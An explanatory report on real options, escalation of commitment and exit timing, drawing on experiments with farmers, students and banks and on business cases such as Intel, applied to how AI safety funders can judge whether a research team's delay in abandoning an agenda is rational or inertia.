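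McGrath and colleagues give the practical example of a company that wanted to offer services through Bluetooth. The project team had planned a large, irreversible investment, assuming that millions of people would have suitable devices within three years. After McGrath advised the team in 2001, it decided to begin with small markets where customers would pay to solve a problem they already had. The company later folded the project into an existing business and closed the separate venture. McGrath and colleagues believe that the smaller early commitment made this easier. The example is helpful, but it comes from the adviser, and nobody can know what the company would have done under the original plan.

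Better evidence would come from many firms. McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, analyzed a large sample of drug company patents and found that the firms' research investments were consistent with option reasoning. But they studied why firms take up new options, which doesn't address Adner and Levinthal's doubt that firms close them in time. Adner and Levinthal had asked for research on how projects end.

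Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?*, replied differently, arguing that escalation is likely mainly in organizations that are regulated or don't seek profit, and that when returns are volatile, the best time to use an option can't be fixed in advance. Guenzel's finding that American firms held on to acquisitions that had happened to become more expensive is some evidence against the first claim. Even if that claim is right, it gives AI safety organizations little reassurance, because many of them are nonprofits or university groups. A safety team inside a company works for a profit-seeking organization, but its own work seldom shows up as a profit or a loss.

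Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that their critics had missed the difference between investments that give a firm privileged access to follow-on projects it can list beforehand and experiments that can reveal projects nobody had imagined. They thought that calling the second case a mere matter of implementation hid a real tradeoff, because efficient ways of abandoning projects have a strategic drawback.

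This dispute is partly about the word "option". McGrath and colleagues are right that unplanned discoveries are valuable, and a team may call that value an option. But large possible gains don't limit the possible losses. A funder that supports an agenda because "we can always stop" is relying on its losses being limited, so it needs some evidence that the organization would stop. Even if a failure to stop would be management's fault, the funder has to value the project under the managers it actually has. Twenty years later, Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024) wrote in *Real Options* that challenges remained over the strategic value of real options and their appropriate use.

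### Does option reasoning shorten failing projects?

In an experiment, Denison (2009), *Capital Budgeting and Escalation of Commitment*, found that people who added real options to a net present value analysis were less inclined to continue a project after bad news than people who used net present value alone. This is evidence against the idea that talk of options merely gives people an excuse to continue. Denison's explanation was that working through the options makes people think more readily of abandoning the project.

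In *Behavioral biases in capital budgeting*, Gnutek ran a small experiment with the same design on finance and economics students in Gothenburg. Each student evaluated a new hard drive for cell phones and then learned that a competitor had released a better product. Continuing was now worth about $42 million and selling the project would bring about $55 million, so the company should have sold. Students rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend continuing. The average rating was 2.1 among those who used real options and 4.7 among those who used net present value, although everyone had the same information about the sale price.

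Another group of students calculated the payback period, the time a project takes to recover its cost, and knew that the company usually accepted no more than three years. The project now needed five. Their average was 3.6, which was not significantly different from that of the students who used real options. Only 48 of the 293 people Gnutek invited completed the experiment, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It is still possible that a crude limit provides much of the benefit of a sophisticated valuation.

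In Gnutek's experiment, participants faced one clear decision, with a definite price for leaving and no career at stake. Adner and Levinthal would expect option reasoning to work under conditions close to these. The result suggests that people are more willing to leave when the price for leaving is stated. The result doesn't show that they would leave a research agenda whose goal can change and whose salvage value nobody knows.

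People may also handle some options worse than others. A *call option* is a right to buy, like a firm's right to expand a project, and a *put option* is a right to sell, like its right to get out of one. Guha (2009), in *Two Essays on Escalation of Commitment*, found that managers were more likely to make poor decisions about puts than about calls, and attributed the difference to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. If the same is true of safety teams, they are more likely to misuse the option to abandon a research agenda than the option to expand it.

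Evidence from working managers is less encouraging than Denison's. Amrit Tiwana, Mark Keil and Robert Fichman studied 123 firms in 2006, and Iowa State University's *Getting real about biz options* (2007) describes their findings. Some managers put more resources into troubled projects because the projects contained real options, such as the chance to expand or change direction later. Tiwana and colleagues considered this rational, so escalation that looks foolish from outside may sometimes be sensible.

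A follow-up study complicates that interpretation. In *The Bounded Rationality Bias in Managerial Valuation of Real Options* (2007), Tiwana, Keil and two other researchers studied managers in 88 firms. The managers saw value in a project's options only when its easily measured benefits were low. Yet a chance to expand or redirect a project doesn't appear just because the main plan is going badly.

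An innocent explanation is that managers have limited attention and look for alternatives when they need them. This fits what Tiwana and Keil call *bounded rationality*, the limits on what people can notice and work out. A less innocent explanation is that managers want to continue and search for a respectable reason. The study doesn't distinguish between the two, and an option that someone discovers for a bad reason may still be real. But in either case, when a struggling team's report mentions option value, this is stronger evidence of the team's difficulties than of how many options it has.

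Denison's results and the managers' behavior are compatible if the effect depends on which option people have in mind. Thinking about the option to abandon makes quitting easier, while thinking about the option to expand gives people a reason to stay. "Option value" can refer to either, so a director who uses the phrase when asking for another year of funding should say what the organization could do at the end of that year, and whether quitting is one of the possibilities.

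### The cost of a strict stopping rule

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to give up some flexibility in the work to keep the flexibility to end it. A firm can restrict a project to certain techniques and uses, and set milestones and a fixed deadline. They expect firms that truly manage projects as options to abandon more of them, to do so earlier, and to be more forgiving of failure. They acknowledge that such firms will waste some of what they learn from unsuccessful projects.

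A hypothetical team in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, has a year to build a lie detector for AI models. The team and its funder agree that success means catching 90 percent of the lies that testers have planted in a large model's answers. After a year, the detector catches 55 percent. But the team has also written a program that traces a model's mistakes back to the training data that caused them, and engineers elsewhere have started using it.

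Under a strict rule, the lie detector project ends, and the program may be abandoned with it. Under a loose rule, the team cites the program as proof that the research is productive and asks for another year on the detector. That argument is poor because the program's success is a reason to fund the program but hardly evidence that the detector will ever work.

The value lost under a strict rule depends on how often failed projects produce something useful. Suppose 20 percent do, and another year's work on the discovery would be worth 60 units. In the other 80 percent, another year would waste 20 units. If the funder extends every project because every team sincerely believes it has found something, the expected result is 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 20, a loss of 4 units per project. Ending them all is better, even though the funder gives up an average of 12 units per project in useful discoveries.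 Extending them all would be worthwhile only if more than 25 percent of failed projects produced something this valuable.

The funder could instead end every project on time and let each team propose its discovery as a new project. Suppose outside reviewers approve 70 percent of the useful discoveries and 20 percent of the rest, and each review uses up 1 unit. The expected gain is then 0.2 × 0.7 × 60 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 20 − 1, or 4.2 units per project. But if the reviewers can't tell which discoveries are useful and approve half of them all, the funder loses 3 units per project and would do better by skipping the reviews and funding no follow-up projects. This is a real danger in AI safety, where qualified outsiders are scarce. The review also has to happen before the deadline, or the team may scatter before the reviewers approve its proposal.

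A stopping rule can allow some changes of plan. The captain in the gold story changed route but kept looking for gold. The interpretability team could try another way of reading the model and still have to catch 90 percent of the lies by the same date. If the team instead wants the funder to judge it by how many engineers use its program, it has changed what counts as success, and the funder should make a new decision. This partly answers McGrath and colleagues' complaint about learning, but a team may also learn that 90 percent was a foolish target.

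A nonprofit that drops a safety research program can publish it for others to develop. This is an advantage over the firms in this debate, which may want to keep dropped discoveries from competitors. Leaving time to publish matters more when the deadline is stricter. Publication won't preserve everything, because some knowledge will exist only in team members' heads and some discoveries are too dangerous to share.

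Very early ideas may have no sensible measure of success. For these, Adner and Levinthal point to *slack search*, in which an organization lets its staff explore with modest resources and little supervision. Nobody needs to prove that such work has failed, because the size of the budget limits the loss. If the interpretability team may spend a tenth of its money this way, that tenth is the most it can lose, even if it never deliberately decides to stop.

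## How much delay option value explains

The nonprofit's eighteen-month delay was easy to divide into six months of useful waiting, four of switching costs and eight of excess because the example specified those figures. To divide real people's delays this way, a researcher has to know when they should have stopped. Several groups of economists have solved this problem by inventing projects whose best stopping point they could calculate. Two other researchers tried to separate the causes of delay in real firms, where nobody can calculate that point exactly.

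### Sixty-three farmers

Musshoff and colleagues used their exit triggers, introduced earlier, to judge the decisions of 63 German farmers in a 2009 online experiment. They recruited the farmers through university alumni networks, so most were young and well educated. Each farmer played the same game 20 times, which gave 1,260 decisions about when to stop.

In each game, the farmer owned a project that paid 1,000 points at first. Every period the payment rose or fell with even odds, by 200 points for 33 of the farmers and by 500 for the other 30. The farmer could end the project at any time and collect 11,000 points, and had to end it by the tenth period. The interest rate was 10 percent, and the instructions did not mention farming. To make the choices matter, the researchers picked one farmer at random and paid them between 300 and 1,000 euros, depending on their score.

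The simple rule is to stop whenever the project pays less than the 1,100 points of interest that the sale money would earn. The project started at 1,000, so under this rule a risk-neutral farmer should have sold it immediately. Under the option rule, the selling threshold starts lower, at 858 points with small steps and 495 with large ones, then climbs to 1,100 by the end because a disappointing project has less and less time to recover. The same should be true of a safety agenda that has to succeed before powerful AI arrives. If timelines shorten, the team should tolerate less disappointment, even if its results are no worse.

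Some farmers might have stayed late because they enjoyed taking risks. To account for this, Musshoff and colleagues had each farmer make ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and used the number of safe choices to set that farmer's interest rate. In the games with large steps, the rates ranged from 6.4 percent for the most risk-seeking farmers to 14.5 percent for the most cautious. Small steps involved less risk, so the rates ranged only from 9.3 to 10.6 percent. Because their rates were low, a few risk-seeking farmers had reason to stay at first even under the simple rule. At 8.7 percent, for example, the sale money would earn 957 points a period, less than the project's 1,000.

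With this correction, the average exit times were as follows, counting the first period as 0:

| | Small steps | Large steps | All farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit under the simple rule | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Exit under the option rule | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Actual exit | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Delay that matches option value | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Excess delay | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The farmers left 5.8 periods later than the simple rule recommends. Option value can account for 4.0 of those periods, a little over two-thirds, and the other 1.8 are excess delay. Using the simple rule alone would overstate their mistake about threefold.

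The average delay of 1.8 periods is a net figure, in which early exits partly offset late ones. Farmers left too late in 51.8 percent of games, too early in 22.1 percent, and in exactly the right period in 26.1 percent. Since each early exit was at least one period early, the late exits must have been nearly four periods late on average, about twice the net delay.

### Did option value cause the waiting?

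The farmers may have waited about four periods for some reason other than option value and happened to be right.

Some of the results suggest that the farmers understood the value of waiting. They tended to leave later in games where the option rule recommended leaving later, although the correlation was a modest 0.3. More cautious farmers left sooner, as the theory predicts, by about 0.4 periods for each additional safe choice in the lotteries. Farmers also accepted lower payments before leaving when the steps were large, with the lowest averaging 587 points, compared with 858 when the steps were small.

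That last result is weaker evidence than it appears. A farmer might ignore volatility and simply quit after two falls in a row. If the payment falls in each of the first two periods, this farmer quits at 800 points in a game with small steps and at 500 in a game with large ones. The farmer seems to tolerate lower payments when volatility is higher, but only because each fall is bigger.

Musshoff and colleagues applied this two-falls rule to the sequences the farmers had seen. Its errors relative to the option rule had a similar average and spread to the farmers' errors. The two-falls rule ignores the interest rate, the sale price and the deadline. In a ten-period game with even odds, it ends a project after about five periods on average, which happens to be close to the option rule's 4.4. Musshoff and colleagues see such shortcuts as a way for people to act on an intuitive sense that waiting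 is valuable. They may be right, but someone who followed the rule would wait just as long in a game where waiting was worth nothing.

### Students, entrepreneurs and more farmers

Musshoff and colleagues suggested that the farmers may have delayed too long because they were attached to farming and brought this feeling into the game. An earlier experiment makes it unlikely that this is the main cause. *Holding on for too long?* (Sandri, Schade and colleagues, 2010) found that most people kept a losing project for even longer than option value would justify, and that entrepreneurs behaved much like everyone else. According to Yu's doctoral thesis, *When Do Entrepreneurs Exit Failing Ventures?* (2025), the sample was 84 non-entrepreneurs and 15 people who ran high-tech firms. Fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups, but the non-entrepreneurs were mainly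 students with no farm to be attached to, and they also held on too long. Cautious people in this experiment did not leave any sooner than the others, unlike the cautious farmers.

A larger study of farmers casts doubt on another explanation, that people simply put off decisions. For *Does timing matter?*, Ihli, Maart-Noelck and Musshoff recruited 135 farmers at a German agricultural fair. Each decided when to buy an irrigation system in one set of games and when to sell one in another. By the option rule, they bought too early in 58.6 percent of games and too late in only 25.2 percent. They sold too late in 46.3 percent and too early in 37.9 percent, a more even split than in the first study.

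The farmers more often bought too early and sold too late, whereas a dislike of deciding would have made them late to do both. Over ten rounds they learned to wait longer before buying, but their selling did not improve significantly. If safety organizations are similar, a director who launches new programs readily may still be slow to close old ones, and may not get much better at it with experience.

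Yu's own experiment shows how inconsistent individuals can be. Yu asked 422 adults to decide when to close each of 12 imaginary ventures whose income tended to fall. Nobody closed all 12 at the best time. Thirty-two people were always too early and 44 were always too late, but 296 closed some ventures too early and others too late. Yu did not reveal the odds for half the ventures, so some errors were unavoidable. Even when participants knew the odds, Yu found no sign that they used them. They seemed to react to the latest run of falling income instead.

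A single late exit is therefore weak evidence about the person who made it. A funder who has seen a director keep one agenda too long can't safely conclude that the director will do so again, and the director may even drop the next one too soon.

### Another explanation based on risk

In Musshoff's analysis, caution is a reason to leave early. Hey and Mari pointed out in *Do People Disinvest Optimally?* that it can also be a reason to stay, depending on how people value money that arrives at different times.

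Suppose a person's satisfaction from a payment is the square root of the amount. They can sell a project now for 144, or keep it and receive 16 now and 121 later, a total of 137. If they care about the total, they should sell. But if they judge each payment separately and add up the satisfaction, selling gives them 12 and keeping gives them 4 + 11, or 15. They will then keep the project, and an observer who compared only the totals would think they had made a mistake.

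Hey and Mari had 74 people at the University of York decide when to end each of 15 projects, and looked for the formula that best matched each person's choices. The separate-payments formula, in a version close to the square-root example, was the single best match for 38 of them. For 50 people, the best formula matched significantly better than one that assumed indifference to risk. A formula that assumed people look only a few periods ahead was never the single best match and tied for best with only two people, so short-sightedness is probably not the main reason for bad timing.

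If Hey and Mari are right, some of the delay that looks excessive may reflect a taste for steady payments. But their participants took home one sum of money at the end, so it is not clear why they would value each payment separately. Hey and Mari also thought this formula might seem odd. They inferred people's attitudes from the same choices they were trying to explain, so they could have mistaken someone who stayed too long out of attachment for someone who prefers steady payments. The farmers' separate lottery choices avoid this problem, but they are useful only if people feel the same way about a lottery as about a project.

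Even if a safety organization really does prefer steady payments, this would not justify delay, because the danger it is paid to reduce does not depend on how steadily the money arrives.

### Banks that stayed open

*Time to exit* (Elfenbein and Knott, 2015) examines whether similar causes operate in real firms, using all US banks between 1984 and 1997. It compares two rational reasons for delay with explanations based on bias and organization.

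The cost of re-entry is the rational reason for staying that is closest to the farmers' game. It can make staying through some bad years worthwhile. The timing of bank exits did not fit this explanation.

It did fit the idea that banks were learning about their own ability. A bank's managers can't be sure how good they are at running it, and a poor year may be bad luck. By keeping the bank open, they learn more and reduce the risk of closing one that would have done well.

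These reasons for waiting last for very different lengths of time. Market conditions never stop changing, so a firm that fears the price of re-entry always has some reason to delay leaving. But a firm that is waiting to learn about its own ability has less reason to wait as results come in, because each new result changes its opinion less than the one before, as with the marbles in Bernanke's urn. A safety team in its second year can reasonably say that its poor results may not reflect what it can do, but a team with equally poor results in its tenth year has much less reason to say so.

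Elfenbein and Knott found that learning did not explain all of the delay. After allowing for it, they found that banks gave bad news about profits less weight than good news, which added to the delay. They also found longer delays where the people running the bank were less likely to own it.

The summary of an earlier version of the study, quoted in Klein's blog post *More on ACAC* (2011), gives a rough idea of the proportions. It reported that a substantial proportion of exits came later than benchmarks that included option value. Most of this extra delay appeared to come from efforts to avoid closing a bank by mistake, though the summary also reported evidence of the biases associated with escalation. A critic who allowed for option value but not for learning would therefore have blamed bias for a delay that was mostly reasonable. Any estimate of excess delay will be too large if the analyst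 misses a good reason for waiting.

It is surprising that the managers with smaller stakes were slower, because in the later laboratory experiment people with a financial stake in a firm closed it later than advisors without one. This may be because a bank manager who owns no shares still has a salary and a position to lose, while the advisors in the laboratory lost nothing when a firm closed. Delay may depend on how much a person gains from the project's survival and how much of its losses they bear. Both factors would then favor delay by the director of a safety nonprofit, whose job may depend on the agenda while the funder and the public bear the losses. This is a conjecture, since this report describes no study of nonprofits that would confirm it.

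The bank study is better evidence about why firms delay than about how long they delay. Elfenbein and colleagues later acknowledged that field studies, including this one, could not pinpoint when a firm should have left, which is partly why they turned to laboratory experiments.

### Why the proportions do not carry over to safety research

Option value justified about two-thirds of the farmers' delay, but that proportion depends on the numbers Musshoff and colleagues chose for their game. A funder can't apply it to other delays and conclude, for example, that twelve of the nonprofit's eighteen months were reasonable. In the earlier example of a project paying 10 a year, if the step had been 2 instead of 5, the owner should have stopped at once, and option value would not have justified any delay.

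A funder would need the corresponding numbers for the agenda in question, but most are unavailable. The farmers knew the odds, the size of each step and the exact sale price. Every period they saw a payment that measured how well the project was doing, and they could not influence it. Even a struggling bank can measure its performance by its profits. A safety team has papers, tools and test results, which do not give a single measure of progress, and it chooses many of the tests itself. The closest thing it has to a sale price is what its staff would achieve on another agenda, which nobody knows.

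Without a profit signal, even an unbiased team would sometimes stop at the wrong time, so an outsider who discovered the mistake years later could not infer bias from it. Unclear results justify longer waits but also give attachment more influence over the decision. The experiments can't show which effect is larger, because their participants did not have to decide what counted as bad news.

The game's deadline also limited how late anyone could be, because a farmer who would never have given up voluntarily still had to leave in the last period. An open-ended research agenda has no such deadline, so the excess delay in safety research could be much longer than any delay Musshoff and colleagues could observe. It could also be shorter if researchers take more care over their life's work than the farmers took over an online game.

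An estimate of excess delay in this field should therefore be a range, with the assumptions stated. Suppose the nonprofit's director says that six of the eight excess months were also spent learning, because the team needed to find out whether the method itself was at fault or only their use of it. The excess is then two months if the funder accepts this and eight if not. The funder can't settle the matter with a profit figure, but can consider the team's history. The team had spent three years on the method before the delay began and should have known a good deal about its own skill, so the true figure is probably nearer to eight.

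## Tests for telling a rational wait from a rationalized one

To narrow the range of two to eight months, the funder can look at how the nonprofit has been waiting. Seven tests help with this, and none requires a profit figure. The tests of information and of losses from delay help show whether the wait is worthwhile, while the others mostly give evidence about why the nonprofit is waiting. A director with a poor motive may still be right to wait, so discovering that motive doesn't show that the nonprofit should move.

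### 1. Information

Waiting has option value only if the organization might learn something that changes what it does. The director should therefore be able to say what observation they are waiting for, when it will arrive and which choice it would change. A good answer might be that another group will publish its test of the method by the end of June, and that the nonprofit will start moving to monitors in July if the method finds fewer than half of the planted flaws. A poor answer would be that the field is moving quickly and the nonprofit wants to see how things develop.

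A funder can ask the team separately what it would do after a good result and after a bad one. If the two plans are the same, the team resembles the students who paid $5 to put off a vacation decision until they had an exam result that few of them needed to decide. The funder can also ask what the team did with the last result it waited for. If the team called that result inconclusive and then named another to wait for, its next request for time deserves less trust.

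Articulate people can pass this test too easily. New AI safety results appear every month, so a director can always name one. The funder still has to check that the result will be strong enough and early enough to matter. In the example of agendas A and B, a signal with 60 percent accuracy addressed the right question, but waiting for it was a mistake. The test can also be unfair to a team that learns mainly by doing. Such a team may have no outside result to wait for, but it should be able to say what it will have tried by a certain date.

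### 2. Trigger

A team that writes down an exit trigger before the results arrive has no bad result to explain away when it chooses the trigger. The funder should ask whether a trigger exists, when the team wrote it, and what the team did if the results reached it. A team passes if it stopped when it had said it would, or if its results are still above the trigger. It fails if it reached the trigger and carried on. Having no trigger is weaker evidence of inertia than carrying on past one, because a team may never have thought of writing one.

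A pass means little if the trigger was so lenient that no plausible result could have reached it. A team can also fail for innocent reasons, because the test may have been faulty or the team may have learned that it had chosen a foolish target. Such an explanation is far more believable if the team reported the fault before it knew its score.

A team should sometimes tighten its trigger, because less remaining time calls for a stricter one, as in the farmers' game. A safety team that wrote its trigger under the August 2026 timelines, for example, should probably have tightened it in November. Tightening a trigger because timelines have shortened suggests that the team is paying attention. Loosening it after a bad result is the change that suggests inertia.

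### 3. Delay cost

The test is whether anyone has estimated the cost of delay, even roughly. Without an estimate, it is easy to treat waiting as free.

For the nonprofit, monitors were better than the old method by $1.5 million. Suppose this advantage would build up evenly over the time left before powerful AI arrives. If five years remain, each month of delay loses $25,000, and a six-month wait loses $150,000. If two years remain, the same wait loses $375,000. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that the awaited result will show that staying with the old method is better by $1 million. Avoiding that mistake is worth at most $200,000, so the wait is narrowly worthwhile if five years remain and clearly a mistake if only two years remain. A director who has done this calculation knows that the decision depends on timelines and that the calculation must be repeated when the forecasts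 change.

A director can choose the inputs to get the answer they want. One defense is to ask how large the loss from waiting would have to be before the team should move. For the team awaiting a signal with 70 percent accuracy, that threshold was about 28 percent of the move's effect. Colleagues who can't agree on the exact loss may still agree on whether it exceeds 28 percent.

A director who fails this test has no basis for saying that the wait is worth it. The wait may still be right, because the harm it causes may be small even if nobody has estimated it.

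### 4. Fresh start

Intel built its early business on memory chips, but by the mid-1980s Japanese companies were making better ones for less, and Intel was losing money. In his memoir *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996), Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, recalled asking its chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that a newcomer would get out of memory chips. Grove asked why they shouldn't walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves. Intel left the business and concentrated on microprocessors, the chips that run computers' programs.

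Asking what a successor would do works because a newcomer has no earlier choice to defend. If a director says a successor would change course but can't explain why they shouldn't do the same, they are probably waiting out of inertia. The current course passes the test if the director thinks a successor would keep to it and gives reasons an outsider would accept.

The newcomer has to inherit everything the present leaders have, including the staff's skills, the contracts and the cost of retraining. Suppose moving the nonprofit to monitors would cost $2 million, but monitors are worth only $1.5 million more than the old method. A sensible successor would keep the old method, even though someone founding a new organization would choose monitors. If a funder asked what a new organization would do, they would wrongly fault the nonprofit.

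Intel's switch away from memory chips was easier than the story suggests. Robert Burgelman showed in *Fading Memories* (1994) that the company routinely gave manufacturing capacity to whichever products earned the most from each silicon wafer, and that this rule had moved most of its capacity away from memory chips before its leaders made up their minds. A nonprofit that has never built a monitor would face a harder switch.

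Moore's answer was useful because he could see the situation clearly once he imagined himself out of it. But a director who has misread the evidence will imagine a successor who misreads it the same way, so a director attached to the current strategy can sincerely pass the test. Asking real newcomers avoids this problem, but they may favor change because they want to make a mark. Intel's example is also famous because the change succeeded, while companies that asked the same question and left a good business too soon are rarely discussed.

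Even a clear answer may not lead to action. Grove recalled that he found it hard to tell colleagues plainly that Intel was leaving memory chips. He also recalled letting one of them persuade him to continue research on a memory product that both knew Intel did not plan to sell.

### 5. Reversal

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias. The paper discusses whether it would be good to make people more intelligent by safe medical means. Many who thought an increase would be bad on balance would also have thought a decrease bad, so they had to believe the current level was about right. If a quantity can take a wide range of values, very few of them are so good that a small change either way makes things worse, and it would be surprising if the current value were one of those few. People who reject a change in both directions should therefore explain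 why the current value can't be improved. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Suppose a laboratory has six researchers working on theory and four on monitors. If the director thinks that moving one researcher in either direction would do harm, the director needs a reason for thinking that six and four is the right split. A director who wants to move people in one direction passes this test immediately, but should explain why they haven't moved them.

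Bostrom and Ord considered several ways to answer the challenge, three of which suit a research team. The first is that something has already adjusted the quantity to its best value. Evolution may have done this for the size of the human heart, and the director may have done it for the laboratory in a careful review last year. But evolution fitted people to conditions that have since changed, and the review may have relied on timelines that nobody now believes.

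Another answer is that any change would have transition costs. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement for this reason, even though the metric system is better. The director can make the same argument against retraining if the cost is large compared with a benefit that would last for years.

The director may also appeal to risk. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument if the possible losses from a change are larger than the possible gains once both are weighted by probability. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because a change may also turn out better than expected.

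They then proposed a *Double Reversal Test* for people who give such answers. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's intelligence, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to keep intelligence where it was. If the higher level is good in that case, Bostrom and Ord argue, the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

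Suppose two of the laboratory's four monitor builders take a year's leave, and the director retrains two theorists to replace them. When the builders return, the laboratory has six people on monitors and four on theory. If the director would keep that split, the argument gives the director a reason to retrain two theorists now.

The test can mislead here. Bostrom and Ord think its answer already takes transition costs into account. This is reasonable in their example, because adding poison would be easy and people refuse for better reasons. But the director may leave the two theorists on monitors only because retraining them again would take four months. That cost is a reason to leave people wherever they are, both before the builders' leave and after it, as it was for the two teams on agendas A and B. To avoid the problem, the director should imagine that the theorists could return to their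 old work without retraining. If the director would still keep them on monitors, the new split is better on its merits, and the only remaining question is whether the improvement justifies the retraining.

The test also works only for something that can be increased or decreased by degrees. A team choosing between two whole agendas has no opposite direction to consider, though it can apply the test to how many people work on each, or to the date of its next review. Bostrom and Ord add that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because the best value is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one.

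### 6. Changed past

The director can test whether past spending is affecting a decision by imagining that the old method arrived last week as a gift, along with the team's current skills, tools and results. Only the past spending differs, so if they would continue with the method after spending $4 million on it but drop it if it had been free, they are honoring a sunk cost. If they would make the same choice in both cases, they pass the test.

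Professional basketball provides something close to this test outside the laboratory. Teams in the National Basketball Association take turns choosing new players, so an early choice uses up a more valuable opportunity. *Beating Irrationality* (Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman, 2012) describes two studies that compared players after adjusting for performance. Players chosen ten places earlier played about 200 more minutes over a season. An early choice may also reflect talent that performance figures miss, so sunk costs may not explain all the difference.

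A safety team invests mostly time, and the evidence for a sunk cost effect is less consistent for time than for money. Herrmann and colleagues cite experiments by Navarro and Fantino, who found a reliable effect for time when people were responsible for spending it. They also cite one researcher who failed to reproduce such results and another who argued that time has no such effect. Passing this test may therefore be better evidence of how a team treats the money it has spent than of how it treats the years.

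When a team asks whether it would still choose a project if it had spent nothing so far, the most common mistake is to imagine away what the spending produced. A team without skilled staff or working software would naturally choose differently, so the question has to leave those in place. People may also know the textbook answer and give it, whatever they would really do. A better test gives two groups of reviewers the same file on the project's prospects, but tells only one group what the project has cost so far. If that group is noticeably keener to continue, the spending is affecting its judgment. Small organizations may not have enough reviewers for this.

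### 7. Symmetry

Good and bad news of equal strength should change a forecast by equal amounts in opposite directions. In Elfenbein's experiment, people with a stake in a firm failed this test because they responded to bad news less than advisors did.

A funder can check for the problem before any result arrives. Suppose a team thinks its method has a 50 percent chance of working and that the next test is equally likely to go well or badly. The funder asks what the team will believe after each result. If the team says 60 percent after a good result and 40 after a bad one, its beliefs are consistent, because the average is 50. If it says 60 and 48, the average is 54, so the team expects to become more confident on average. If it has grounds for that expectation, its estimate should already be 54 percent.

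When the result comes, the funder can compare the team's new forecast with the one it promised. A team that promised to forecast 40 percent if the result was bad, and then forecasts 48, needs to point to something in the result that it had not foreseen. One round shows very little, but a pattern in the differences over several rounds is good evidence of bias.

A team that updates correctly may move by more percentage points after bad news than after good news, or the reverse. Suppose a test goes well 60 percent of the time if the method works and 40 percent if it doesn't. A team that starts out 90 percent confident in the method should rise to about 93 percent after a good result but fall to about 86 percent after a bad one, because it already expected good news. Evidence also varies in strength, and one failure on the most important task may rightly outweigh three modest successes elsewhere.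 The funder and the team should therefore agree beforehand on how strong each piece of evidence will be.

A team can fail in the other direction by overreacting to bad news. That is a warning that it may quit too soon.

### Combining the results

No single test is conclusive, but a funder can combine several by asking how often each result would occur under each explanation. As an invented example, suppose the funder starts at even odds between a rational waiter and an inert team. Suppose also that a rational waiter fails to act on its own trigger 20 percent of the time, perhaps because the trigger was badly written, and an inert team fails to act 60 percent of the time.

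A miss is three times as likely from an inert team, so one miss raises the odds of inertia from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 percent. A second miss triples the odds again to 9:1, or 90 percent.

The second step requires the misses to be independent. Suppose the nonprofit missed one trigger in March because another group's test was late, and missed another in June because the same test was still late. The June miss then adds almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near 75 percent.

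The result also depends on the funder's initial estimate. If the funder had good reason to think that only one such team in five was inert, the first miss would raise the probability that this team is inert to 43 percent, and the second would raise it to 69 percent.

Passed tests are evidence too. If the 20 and 60 percent figures applied to all seven tests, and the tests were independent, a rational waiter would have a 79 percent chance of failing at least one. A funder who treated any failure as proof of inertia would then misjudge most of the teams that were waiting for good reasons. A rational waiter is twice as likely to pass each test, so each pass halves the odds of inertia. Two failures and five passes give 9 to 32 odds of inertia, a probability of about 22 percent, compared with 90 percent when the funder looked only at the two failures.

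In practice the tests overlap. A director who speaks well will do better on the information and fresh-start tests, and one who misreads the evidence may pass both but fail the symmetry test. Some passes are also nearly worthless as evidence. If 90 percent of rational waiters and 70 percent of inert teams can name a result they are waiting for, passing the information test lowers a 90 percent probability of inertia only to 87.5 percent, while failing it triples the odds of inertia. The figures for real teams are unknown, so the calculation is mainly useful as a caution against making too much of one result.

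### Reviews, judges and who decides

If the tests suggest inertia, the gentlest remedy is to tell the people involved. Herrmann and colleagues recount that in 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed first warning biased decision-makers, then describing the bias to them, giving them personal feedback, and finally training them extensively. The alternative is to replace the decision-maker, which for an organization may just mean giving one decision to someone else.

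A *precommitted review* fixes in advance when someone will reconsider the agenda, what evidence they will use, and what happens by default if they can't agree. If review panels behave like Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students, the default will usually prevail when opinion on an agenda is evenly divided. A grant that ends in June unless the panel renews it is therefore a stronger safeguard than one that continues unless the panel objects.

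Forecasts can change sharply within three months, so a fixed review date can turn out to be too late. The organization could name events that would bring the review forward, such as a large revision to timelines, but allow nothing to postpone it. A strict review will also discard some useful by-products, as the lie detector team's funder found.

Outside judges have no project to defend, but they may know too little to be useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It is a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, written by an AI model, for testing whether AI models share experienced researchers' preferences. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

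Before the discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair about which proposal was better about 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Among judgments that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, agreement was 68 percent. It reached 77 percent in the final set, which included only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Agreement was measured against people outside the discussion, so the improvement can't be explained only by two people talking each other into the same answer.

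A funder who asks one expert to choose between two agendas may therefore get an answer that depends mostly on which expert they asked. The funder would do better to ask several judges, let them talk, and act only on large differences. However, the researchers made these judgments quickly, spending around ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, by one LessWrong commenter's estimate. Judges with a week and a three-year record of results should do better. Their job would also be easier if the funder asked whether a team had reached its written trigger instead of which agenda was more promising.

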